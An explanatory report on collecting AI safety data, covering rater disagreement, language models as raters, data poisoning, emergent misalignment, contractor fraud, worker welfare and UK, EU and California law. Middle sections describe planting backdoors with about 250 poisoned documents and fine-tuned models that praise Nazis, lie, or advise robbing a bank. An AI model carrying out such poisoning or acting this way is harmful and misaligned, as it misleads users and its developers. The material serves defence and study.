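Raters sometimes disagree because they are answering different questions. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. The raters also left 5,372 optional comments.

Raters were told to concentrate on the image, but many also judged the prompt. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is. Yikes". Others treated technical faults as harm. One rater thought a distorted face showed that the person was in pain, though another dismissed a similar distortion as harmless. Raters sometimes paid so much attention to nudity that they seemed to overlook stereotypes in the same picture. A third of the raters left no comments, so the study can't show how common these habits were.

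Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that guidelines influence which images raters flag. Their experiment did not test this, because every rater had the same instructions. The best evidence that wording matters comes from asking each rater both how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it. The table gives some of the average scores on a scale from 0 to 4.

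| Raters | Harmful to me | Harmful to others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |

Asking men to rate harm to other people instead of themselves raised their average score by 0.36, more than the 0.21 difference between men and women when they rated harm to themselves. A developer who recruits a balanced pool but doesn't specify whose harm to rate could therefore introduce more variation than the recruitment was meant to capture.

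The researchers suspected that women gave higher scores because many of the images showed women in sexual or stereotyped ways. They removed 350 images about sex or gender and repeated the comparison between the two questions. The contrast between men and women hardly changed, so those images were not the main cause.

A developer can prevent some of these problems by asking raters separate questions about the prompt, the answer and its technical quality. The instructions should also state whose harm the rater is judging.

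### Finding out why raters disagree

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of rater disagreement, each with a different remedy. If a rater has misunderstood the task, the developer should improve rater training. If the policy is unclear, the developer should rewrite it. If raters have different values, clarifying the policy won't resolve the disagreement, and the developer has to decide whose view the model should follow.

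Asking raters to explain every label takes time, and people can't always describe accurately how they reached a decision. The researchers therefore tried to infer each rater's rules from the labels alone. For their first tests, they used GPT-4o to list 483 concepts relevant to safety, such as ammunition. Software then marked which concepts were present in each text, and the researchers fitted a simple model to each rater's labels. One version learns rules of the form "unsafe if A and B are present, or if C is present", and treats everything else as safe.

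To check the method, the researchers told one language model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The rules the method inferred correctly reflected this difference. The method was less exact with five ordinary model raters, predicting their labels with 71% to 83% accuracy on BeaverTails and 74% to 80% on another safety dataset. The abstract's figure of more than 80% holds for only three of the five raters, and only on BeaverTails.

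Applied to the human raters in DICES, the method found examples of all three causes:

- Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply.
- Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject or asked a friendly follow-up question instead of refusing. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them.
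- In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials were more likely than older raters to call this unsafe.

Majority vote would hide all of these patterns. Most demographic groups had rules that flagged as unsafe some replies the majority had called safe. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding such rules from under-represented groups to the majority's rules, to cover harms that any group recognises. Because the added rules can only mark more text as unsafe, they would also bring in each group's false alarms, and a model trained with the combined rules might refuse too much.

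The explanations for group differences are also tentative. There are only 350 conversations, so a rule that combines four conditions may describe just one or two conversations. The researchers do not claim that group membership causes people to rate a certain way, and they warn against using the rules to predict what individuals will think. The method is more useful for choosing which cases to discuss with raters before revising the policy.

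### Language models as raters

A language model can apply a written policy to millions of answers, and a developer can run it again whenever the policy changes. But replacing human raters with a model doesn't remove disagreement. When Oesterling and colleagues had five models label answers about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of items, including pairs from the same company.

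Some researchers have tried to recover human variety by telling a model to answer as, for example, a Black woman with a college degree. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this with 23 open models. They compared the models' ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy with those of 971 people whose gender, age, ethnicity and education were known. Their measure takes account of how a group's ratings spread across the scale:

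similarity = 1 − (average distance between the two sets of ratings / longest possible distance)

The distance is how far the model's ratings would have to move along the scale to match the group's. A similarity of 1 means the ratings match perfectly, and 0 means the model's ratings are at one end of the scale and the group's are at the other.

Without a demographic instruction, the models were closest to White and college-educated raters and equally close to men and women. For post-trained models, adding the instruction made almost no difference on average, but it slightly raised similarity to White people and men and lowered similarity to Black people, Asian people and women.

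The loss was greatest for offensiveness. Telling a model to answer as a Black person lowered its similarity to Black raters by 0.074, and telling it to answer as a Black woman lowered its similarity to Black women by 0.087. The next table shows why by comparing the actual gap between each group's average offensiveness rating and the average for all raters with how far the instruction moved the models' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

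| Group | Real difference | Change after the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black raters and produced a false one for women, whose ratings were almost the same as everyone else's. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the instruction brings out a stereotype of the group. Larger models were generally more accurate but responded no better to the instruction.

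By contrast, the ratings of models that had only been pretrained moved closer to those of nearly every group. The researchers therefore suspect that post-training causes the problem. Using a model from before post-training would not solve it, though, because these models' ratings moved only 0.014 closer on average, and the post-trained models had started 0.077 closer to human ratings.

The study used English text. It had only about six ratings for each item, so it gives only rough estimates of any one group's opinion of a particular comment. It also left out the safety ratings in DICES, which use a different scale. The models might do better or worse on those, but a developer has no good reason to assume that simulated group members can replace real ones.

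### Whose judgement should count

The case for a representative pool is that a chatbot serves the whole public, so the public should decide what it may say. Ali and colleagues cite the argument that people with similar backgrounds have shaped AI safety, which makes their decisions less legitimate. But representation alone doesn't protect minorities. In the earlier joke example, a majority vote by a perfectly representative pool would overrule the 80% of the minority who found the joke harmful. It is also unclear which public a global product should represent, since law and custom differ between countries.

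Those who would give priority to raters from affected groups reply that the people who bear a harm are the best judges of it. Members may recognise a coded insult that outsiders miss, or know that a word is friendly when they use it among themselves. But members disagree with one another, and a few recruits can't speak for a whole community. Some disputes involve two affected groups, such as a religious minority and the gay people whom its teachings criticise. For many harmful outputs, such as instructions for making a poison, everyone is a potential victim and a rater's identity gives them no special knowledge.

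Trained experts are the obvious choice for rating replies about the poison, because averaging the guesses of five uninformed raters doesn't make up for their lack of knowledge. Experts also apply a detailed policy more consistently if they have practised on the same examples. However, they may treat a question of values as a technical one. For example, the experts who labelled DICES accepted replies that changed the subject, but raters who wanted the chatbot to challenge a harmful claim had not misunderstood anything.

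The remaining option is to write the values down and have a model apply them, as Anthropic did for harmlessness in *Constitutional AI*. Outsiders can read and criticise a published policy, but not the private reasoning of hundreds of raters. Using a model also spares people from reading disturbing material. Ali and colleagues object that fixed principles avoid human disagreement instead of resolving it, because whoever writes them has already decided whose values count. The policy's wording also leaves room for interpretation, so the choice of model affects the labels.

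No experiment has trained otherwise identical models under all four arrangements, so the evidence does not favour one for every harm. Choosing by category makes more sense. Experts can judge dangerous technical content, a pool with enough members of the targeted group can judge stereotypes and insults, and a representative pool suits questions of taste and public controversy. A model can then apply the resulting policy to most of the data, while people check a sample that includes the cases where models disagree.

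Developers should keep the individual ratings as well as the combined label. They can then try another rule for combining the ratings, or check which groups of raters disagreed with a label, without paying anyone to rate the answers again.

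## Faulty, fake and poisoned contributions

Good instructions and a well-chosen pool of raters achieve little if contributors do the work badly or dishonestly. Careless contributors misread the task or rush through it. Fraudulent ones want the pay without the work, so they may run several accounts or have a chatbot write their answers. Attackers want the trained model to misbehave and try to make their submissions look normal.

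Sabotage does more damage than carelessness. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers, and one rater judges 100 of them. If that rater chooses at random and everyone else is right, the data will contain about 50 errors. If that rater always picks the worse answer, the data will contain 100.

*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, describes a contractor who has trained models for several AI companies and admitted to doing both. The contractor wasn't sure that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. One saboteur's ratings may indeed matter little, since honest raters can outvote them. But some attacks need only a small number of examples, however much good data surrounds them.

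### A few hundred poisoned documents

Data poisoning means deliberately placing material in training data so that the model misbehaves. In one form, the backdoor, the model behaves normally until a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an impractical amount of writing.

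*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

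The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. The documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers could measure this harmless behaviour during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests often shows up only after fine-tuning.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 200, and a rise of 50 was enough to make the text noticeably garbled. The table compares 250 documents with the number an attacker would need to poison 0.1% of the training text, based on the poisoned documents' average length of 1,680 tokens.

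| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

When attackers need a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed percentage of the corpus, a developer can't make poisoning harder by adding more clean text. A larger corpus gives attackers more places to put the same few documents and makes the documents harder to find. If 250 poisoned documents are hidden among 100 million, someone who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5% chance of finding any.

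In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and an attacker could become one, although Souly and colleagues note that few people have studied how practical this would be. A single contributor can supply hundreds of examples, as the busiest workers in Ganguli and colleagues' collection did.

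The figure of 250 is not a general threshold. More complex behaviours may take more examples, and Olmo 3's corpus was over 20 times larger than any in this experiment. The researchers also did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. When they continued pretraining on clean text, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened.

### How narrow faults spread

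Bad examples can also cause harm that nobody intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

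The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, it was 6%, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026).

Training on wrong advice has a similar effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice told them to rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and reviewers of collected data are more likely to miss it.

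Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with the rest of their behaviour. In support, they found a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

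A few mistakes probably won't cause misalignment. In training sets of 6,000 examples, it appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to almost eliminate it.

Later studies disagree about which models are vulnerable, so a developer can't assume that a model is safe because a similar one was. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared in both training runs for only two of twelve open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), however, Betley and colleagues had seen one of their strongest effects in a 32-billion-parameter coding model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship with size among eight open models, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that seemingly minor properties of the training data could change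 the result.

Stopping training earlier often helps. In five of the seven training runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment, they could have avoided it by stopping once the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task.

### Stating the purpose of harmful examples

Betley and colleagues also made a version of their dataset in which the insecure code was the same but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. The researchers thought this was because an assistant who supplies flawed code to a teacher need not have bad intentions, while one who gives it to an unsuspecting customer probably does.

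*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a general method. Each training example is preceded by an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour, and the instruction is left out when people use the model. The instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model's general character to change. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. For the insecure code, telling the model that its code often contained a subtle error also worked, but a nearly identical instruction that didn't mention the error did not.

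The method also greatly weakened a backdoor, using an instruction saying that the assistant was evil only when the prompt contained an unusual token. The instruction did not identify the trigger or the poisoned examples.

However, the misbehaviour can return when a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 after training it on the version with a legitimate purpose. It was almost never misaligned on ordinary questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the questions mentioned preparing materials for a class. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study in which inoculation made two of six models more willing to misbehave when explicitly asked to.

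Diluting bad data with good data can hide the problem in the same way. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in ordinary tests, but 22.3% of the time when instructed to format its answers like code. Wang and colleagues' threshold of 75% for bad code may therefore be too high, because their tests did not resemble the training data.

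The safest course for red-team data is probably to keep harmful answers out of the examples that a model learns to imitate. They can still be used as the rejected answers in preference pairs or to train a classifier. If a developer needs a model to imitate them, for example to produce flawed code for security training, the request in each example should state that purpose. A note in the dataset's records is not enough, because the model is not trained on it. The developer should then test the model with prompts that resemble the examples, including the wording of the stated purpose.

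### Answers written by chatbots

In September 2026, Cox reported that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed several contractors for using AI to do their work. Some of the projects have more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document. One contractor shared what appeared to be a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which supplies contractors, said that its contracts prohibit using AI to complete tasks and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so.

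Cox relies on anonymous contractors and leaked documents, which cannot show how common the practice is. Studies of other paid online work give very different estimates:

- Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarise text.
- Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones in mid-2025. They suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk.
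- Of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online, 44 had noticed AI-written ones, according to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026).

When raters submit a chatbot's judgement instead of their own, the developer loses an independent check on its models. Suppose five raters each have a 20% chance of misjudging an answer. The majority will be wrong about 6% of the time if they work independently, but 20% of the time if they all copy the same chatbot and it has that error rate. The raters would also agree perfectly, which the developer might mistake for a sign of quality.

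Even honest raters shift towards the labels a model suggests when they see them. In an experiment with 410 people, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that suggested labels had this effect and made raters more confident but no faster. Grading the model against the resulting labels raised its F1 score on some categories by as much as 0.56. A safety classifier tested on such labels could score highly while repeating the suggesting model's mistakes.

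Answers copied from a chatbot also lack the variety that a developer recruits different people to provide. Occhipinti and colleagues found that models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. In red teaming, a chatbot with ordinary safety training would probably refuse to write the worst attacks, so the dataset would lack them.

Using AI openly can improve preference data. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people and language models curated preference data together. The combination beat people working without AI by 87% to 81% in one comparison and 77% to 76% in another, and it helped most on tasks with checkable answers. The developer of that dataset knew which judgements came from a model, which isn't possible when contributors hide their use of AI.

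### Defences and their gaps

| Defence | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and expertise checks | False qualifications, some multiple accounts | A real expert who pastes in a chatbot's answer |
| Attention checks | People who don't read the question | Chatbots, attentive saboteurs |
| Duplicate detection | Copied answers, templates with a few words changed | Paraphrases |
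| Hidden test items | Random clicking, misunderstood rules | Occasional sabotage, chatbots that know the answer |
| Records of origin | Other work by a contributor already under suspicion | False entries |
| Limits on one contributor's share | Excessive influence by one person | Several people or accounts working together |
| Trial training runs | Broad changes in the model's behaviour | Backdoors with an unknown trigger |

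A good record on a platform is weak evidence of honesty. Everyone in Xu and Malkin's study had an approval rate above 98%, including the Mechanical Turk workers. Attention checks, which ask for a particular response to show that someone has read the question, are weak too. Three small open models passed the embedded checks in every run of a test survey in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026).

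Reviewers for OpenAI's projects look for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and work finished very quickly. According to Cox, their instructions forbid AI-detection software as unreliable and tell them not to reveal what made them suspicious. But honest people can also work quickly or write in a formulaic style. Xu and Malkin found records of copying and pasting more useful, although they had no certain proof of who had used AI. Disabling copy and paste reduced AI use on Mechanical Turk but also lowered answer quality. A request not to use AI may be worth including, since none of the 50 Prolific participants who received one appeared to use it.

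Developers can mix hidden test items, tasks whose answers they already know, in with the real work. Someone who picks at random between two answers has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting ten test items right. A saboteur who reverses 5% of their ratings is much harder to catch, with a 36% chance of making no deliberate error on 20 test items. The items need clear answers, or the developer will penalise honest disagreement.

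A record of origin should show who wrote or rated each item, when, under which instructions and with what AI help. If the developer catches someone cheating, it can find everything else that person submitted. Deleting those items from the dataset does not remove their effect from a model already trained on them, so the developer also needs to know which models used which version of the data.

Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the limit on each contributor should be a fixed number of items, not a percentage of the dataset. A 1% limit allows 50 items in a dataset of 5,000 but 1,000 items in one of 100,000. But a low limit also restricts the best contributors, and experts in some subjects are scarce.

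In a trial run, the developer trains one copy of a model with a new batch of data and another without it, then compares them. Looking inside the model may reveal trouble earlier than its answers do. Wang and colleagues saw an internal pattern linked to toxic characters strengthen when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. A trial on a small model takes less compute but could be falsely reassuring, since Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in very large models. Even a full-size trial can miss a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger.

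## Contributor welfare and legal limits on collection

Contributors need protection because they read the abuse, write the threats and look at the pictures that go into a safety dataset. *Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found burnout, anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder among people who do this kind of work. Research on how to support them has concentrated on full-time content moderators, whose employers may offer training and counselling. Crowdworkers often do similar work alone, for a company they never deal with directly.

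### Who agrees to do the work

Qian and colleagues held hour-long sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and 3 employees of crowdsourcing platforms. They showed each person mock-ups of warnings, filters and ways to opt out, and asked how to improve them.

Many workers wanted to know what a task would show them before they accepted it. One had abandoned a task as too "brutal". Another became stressed partway through a task but saw no way to skip the worst parts. Several task designers feared that a detailed warning would leave them with too few participants.

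People also disagreed about what "sensitive" means. One task designer took it to mean private information about workers, while another thought of Netflix's notices about nudity, violence and drugs. A task without a warning upset one worker, who guessed that its designer had seen nothing sensitive in it. A developer could avoid some of this confusion by using the categories of its harm taxonomy in its warnings.

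Warnings and opt-outs also change who does the rating. Suppose 60 of 100 raters would call a set of racist jokes harmful, and a third of those 60 decline the task because of its subject. If everyone else stays, the share who call the jokes harmful falls from 60% to 50% (40 of 80). One worker in the study had been hurt by racist content and particularly wanted platforms to respect a request not to see it. The developer may most need the judgement of people like this worker. It can record how many people from each group decline and recruit others from the same group, although the material may bother the replacements less.

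Those who stay may become less sensitive to harmful material. One worker had become used to it, and a task designer worried that the work was "a little numbing". A numbed rater might accept insults that would hurt a user, but Qian and colleagues did not compare anyone's ratings over time, so their study can't show whether this happens.

### Pay, time and training

AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes the conditions of data workers in the United States, based on 15 interviews and a survey of 160 people. AWU-CWA is a union for workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. The report covers data work in general, including rating search results, so many respondents may rarely see harmful material.

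The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three more hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. For the median worker, three unpaid hours a week would reduce the effective rate to about $13.60 an hour, and eight would reduce it to about $11.80.

Of those surveyed, 87% said they were regularly given tasks they lacked adequate training for. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half thought the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. The report also describes limited or no access to mental health benefits, but its main figure for this, that 23% had health insurance from their employer, is only an indirect measure of access to counselling.

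AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that these conditions lead to riskier AI systems. They base this on workers' accounts of their own output, not on a comparison of labels made under better and worse conditions. Their conclusion is most plausible for time limits. Weidinger and colleagues' raters needed about 12 minutes per dialogue, so a rater with only six would have to skim or guess.

Other evidence is more direct but still limited. Ganguli and colleagues paid crowdworkers by the task, and some submitted repetitive attacks. One worker told Qian and colleagues that a task was so stressful that they skipped the designer's request for feedback, so the designer never learned what was wrong with the task. Neither case shows how much worse a trained model became as a result.

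Workers who fear dismissal may also hesitate to report faults, such as instructions that make no sense. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, recounts media reports from 2025 that workers improving Google's Gemini models at the contractor GlobalLogic lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions.

### Unannounced material at Outlier

Scale AI, which is partly owned by Meta, owns Outlier, a platform where contractors train AI models for various clients. In April 2026, The Guardian's investigation *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* described Outlier contractors who had to transcribe the soundtracks of pornography or label photos of dead animals. Some encountered police calls that described violent scenarios. One doctoral student said they had been told to expect no nudity or gore, "but then I would get an audio transcript thing for porn".

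According to Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers*, Scale AI responded that contributors can choose when and how they take part. A source familiar with the company said nobody has to work on material that makes them uncomfortable. A Greek summary of the investigation, in.gr's *Κατάσκοποι στις ζωές των άλλων* (2026), also reports an unnamed source's claim that Scale AI does not handle pornography or child abuse material. The claim about pornography conflicts with the student's account.

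In a general policy statement that doesn't mention these accounts, Scale AI promises advance notice of sensitive content, weekly wellness sessions and the right to leave a project without consequences. The company may have followed this policy on projects it had marked as sensitive while workers encountered disturbing items in other projects. The Guardian spoke to ten workers, too few to show how often this happened, and their accounts don't cover the quality of the resulting data. But they show why a right to opt out gives workers little protection without an accurate warning.

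### Protective measures

| Measure | Intended benefit | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Specific warnings | People can decline before they see the material | Fewer participants, and possibly anxiety beforehand |
| Skipping or leaving without penalty | Ends exposure that the warning didn't prevent | Missing ratings for the most upsetting items |
| Limits on exposure | Less harm from repeated viewing | More contributors to recruit and train |
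| Blurring | Raters see only as much as they need | May hide the detail that decides the label, and does nothing for text |
| Counselling | Help for people who are already distressed | Doesn't reduce exposure |
| Pay by time | No reward for rushing | Someone has to record the hours |
| Models for the worst material | Fewer people see it | The model's mistakes enter the data |

Qian and colleagues asked people what they wanted but did not test whether any of these measures prevents distress. They note that some platforms already let task designers mark a study as sensitive or restrict it to adults who accept such content, but that it is unclear which of these methods works best. Research on social media suggests that some warnings may make people anxious in advance, especially those who have experienced trauma.

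A right to stop a task is of little use to people who lose the whole fee if they stop. Several workers therefore wanted partial payment for unfinished tasks. One task designer agreed and said they would still use the incomplete data. A developer that adopts this approach should analyse where people stop, because the missing ratings will cluster around the most disturbing items.

Higher pay for harmful material is more contentious. Some workers, who were earning as little as about $12.50 an hour, suggested $30 to $50 for it. A task designer replied that extra money would attract people who should avoid such material. One platform employee proposed letting workers choose between one harmful question and five additional harmless ones for the same total pay. But the harmful question would pay more per minute, so workers would still have a financial incentive to choose it.

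Paying by time also raises a privacy problem. Outlier uses software that takes screenshots while people work. A source at Scale AI told the Guardian that this was for paying them accurately. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries in October 2026 about the data Outlier collects on its workers. Scale AI rejected the allegations, and regulators had not established any wrongdoing by early November. A developer could avoid screenshots by timing a small pilot and then paying a fixed, generous amount per item.

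Using models can reduce exposure the most. Suppose a classifier sorts 100,000 images, and people check only the 5,000 it is least sure about and a random 1% of the rest. They see 5,950 images instead of 100,000. However, a classifier can miss violations, as the automated judge in Pluralis did. The random sample is meant to reveal such errors, so the developer can't safely eliminate it.

### Why red teamers can't test for child abuse images

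Red teamers collect useful training examples by getting models to produce harmful outputs such as threats, but they may commit a crime if the output is an image of child sexual abuse. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that it is illegal in Britain to create, possess or distribute such images, even if AI generated them. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) warns that a tester could break the law by inadvertently producing an image.

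Developers therefore can't follow the usual cycle of attack and repair, because they can't ask contributors to prompt a model to produce these images, and they can't send the images to raters or store them as rejected answers. One justification for such strict rules is that a generated image can still harm a real child. The factsheet notes that offenders often use the likeness of children they know or of existing victims, and that they use generated images for blackmail. Offenders could also easily claim a broad exception for research.

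Written material can be illegal too. British law bans possession of any item containing advice on sexually abusing children. This ban could cover a saved chatbot answer that gives such advice, so developers of language models need to consult lawyers before they store answers like this.

### Britain's exception for authorised testers

The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, though only some of its provisions came into force that June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). It gives the government the power to create a defence for authorised testers. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) sets out how this would work, based on the bill as it stood in November 2025:

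- Ministers write regulations that establish the defence, and both Houses of Parliament must approve them.
- The Secretary of State authorises particular people or organisations, without a further vote.
- Each authorisation can carry conditions, and the Secretary of State can change, suspend or withdraw it.
- The regulations may include fines for testers who break the conditions and fees to cover the government's costs.

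AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation could be authorised to test AI models for child abuse images, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. A legal defence for these testers would also cover tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without the subject's consent. *L Hanson to L Davies of Gower*, a minister's letter about the amendments, adds tests for advice on grooming children.

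As of late 2026, the government does not appear to have made the regulations, and developers can't rely on the defence until it does. Testing would also remain voluntary, although the children's charity NSPCC wants it to be compulsory, as The Independent's *Law change set to allow AI testing* reports.

The same Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed to create child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. In late August, the text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) showed this offence as not yet in force. The government says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse, not at ordinary AI developers. A researcher who obtained such a model to study it would still need a defence.

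On 6 November 2026, it became a crime to possess pornography showing strangulation, suffocation, sex between relatives or people pretending to be under 16, according to PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026). The ban covers AI-generated images that look like real people. It also applies to material acquired before that date, which affects datasets that developers may already hold. People with a legitimate reason to have an image have a defence, but training a classifier may not qualify. A filter built to earlier legal definitions would leave some of these images in the data.

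### Testing without the images

Without authorisation, developers can use indirect checks. They can check the training images by hash matching, as LAION did for LAION-5B.

A developer can also disconnect the image generator and test only the filter that screens users' requests. This produces no pictures and shows how many written requests the filter would block, but it doesn't show what the model would draw if one got through.

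A tester can use unrelated prompts to check separately whether a model can produce adult nudity and whether it can produce realistic pictures of children, both of which are lawful. If it can do both, it may be able to combine them. If it can't produce nudity, the danger is probably lower. Neither result shows how the model would respond to a determined offender. The British government's memorandum similarly says that, under the old law, developers could not identify when safeguards failed or verify that a remedy worked.

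### Disclosure rules in the EU and California

For most other material, the law requires developers to describe their training data but lets them decide how to filter it. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. Developers whose models were already on the market have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, developers list the main datasets, the types and approximate amounts of data, and the most heavily used web domains, and describe in general terms how they avoided or removed illegal content. Anthropic's data summary for Claude Opus 5 is one example.

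The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to keep more detailed records, including how they obtained and selected data and what they did to detect unsuitable sources, such as those with child abuse images. Regulators can request these records, but the public can't. For the most capable models, the code lists filtering training data as an example of a safety measure, but companies may choose other measures if they reduce the risk enough.

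California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a summary of their training datasets online. The summary must state, among other things, where the data came from, whether it includes personal information, and whether the developer cleaned or modified it and for what purpose. The law does not require developers to apply any particular filter to the data.

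A developer could satisfy the European template and the Californian law with a few general sentences about its filters. Neither requires the developer to report the share of documents removed or the measured effect on the model. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that companies' accounts lacked these two details, among others.
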